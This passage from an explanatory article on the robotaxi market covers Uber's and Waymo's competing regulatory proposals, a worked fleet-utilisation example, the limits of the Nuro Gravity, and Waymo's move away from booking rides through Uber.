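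They also want different laws. In New Jersey, Uber proposed requiring human drivers to provide at least 85% of the trips on any robotaxi platform during a three-year pilot. This would suit a company with many human drivers and shut out one with none. Waymo supported high licence fees for new operators, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up.

### Do robotaxi operators need Uber's customers?

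The case for Uber is that it can keep robotaxis busy. Demand for rides varies through the week, but a robotaxi costs its owner money even when parked. Suppose a city needs 1,000 rides an hour on Friday night and 300 on a weekday morning, and each car can provide two rides an hour. An operator that wants to serve everyone through its own app needs 500 cars, and 350 of them sit idle in the morning. On Uber, the operator could supply 150 cars that stay busy all week while human drivers cover the peaks.

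Uber can also cover trips that a robotaxi cannot make. The Gravity can drive itself only at up to 45 mph within two counties, so it cannot take a passenger from Palo Alto to San Francisco by freeway. On Nuro's own app, that passenger would find no car and might not come back. Uber can send a human driver and offer the Gravity for a shorter trip the next day. A small fleet benefits most, because it has too few cars to offer short waits by itself.

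Waymo shows that an operator can find enough customers without Uber. It sells all its Bay Area rides directly, and its busiest month in California was September 2026. Its own app lets it avoid sharing the fare, control how staff clean and dispatch the cars, and give every customer the service they chose. Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026) reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called booking a Waymo through Uber a "crapshoot" because riders aren't guaranteed one.

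Even with direct booking, Waymo's cars had no passengers for nearly half of their recent California miles. Some empty miles are unavoidable because a car has to reach its next customer. A direct test of whether Uber keeps the cars busier would compare passenger miles per car in Austin and Atlanta, where riders book through Uber, with those in similar cities where they book through Waymo.

A supplier probably needs Uber less as its fleet grows. Waymo accepted Uber's terms when it entered Austin and Atlanta, and gave notice once it had thousands of cars and a well-known name. Another supplier could do the same, which is a good reason for Uber to own the Gravitys, since a supplier can't move cars that belong to Uber or its fleet partners to another app. But Uber then bears the cost of every hour a car sits idle.

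Uber says the end of exclusivity will let it bring other companies' robotaxis to Austin and Atlanta. The Gravity could be one of them, but at the contract's average pace Uber would have fewer than 2,000 by January 2028 for all its markets.
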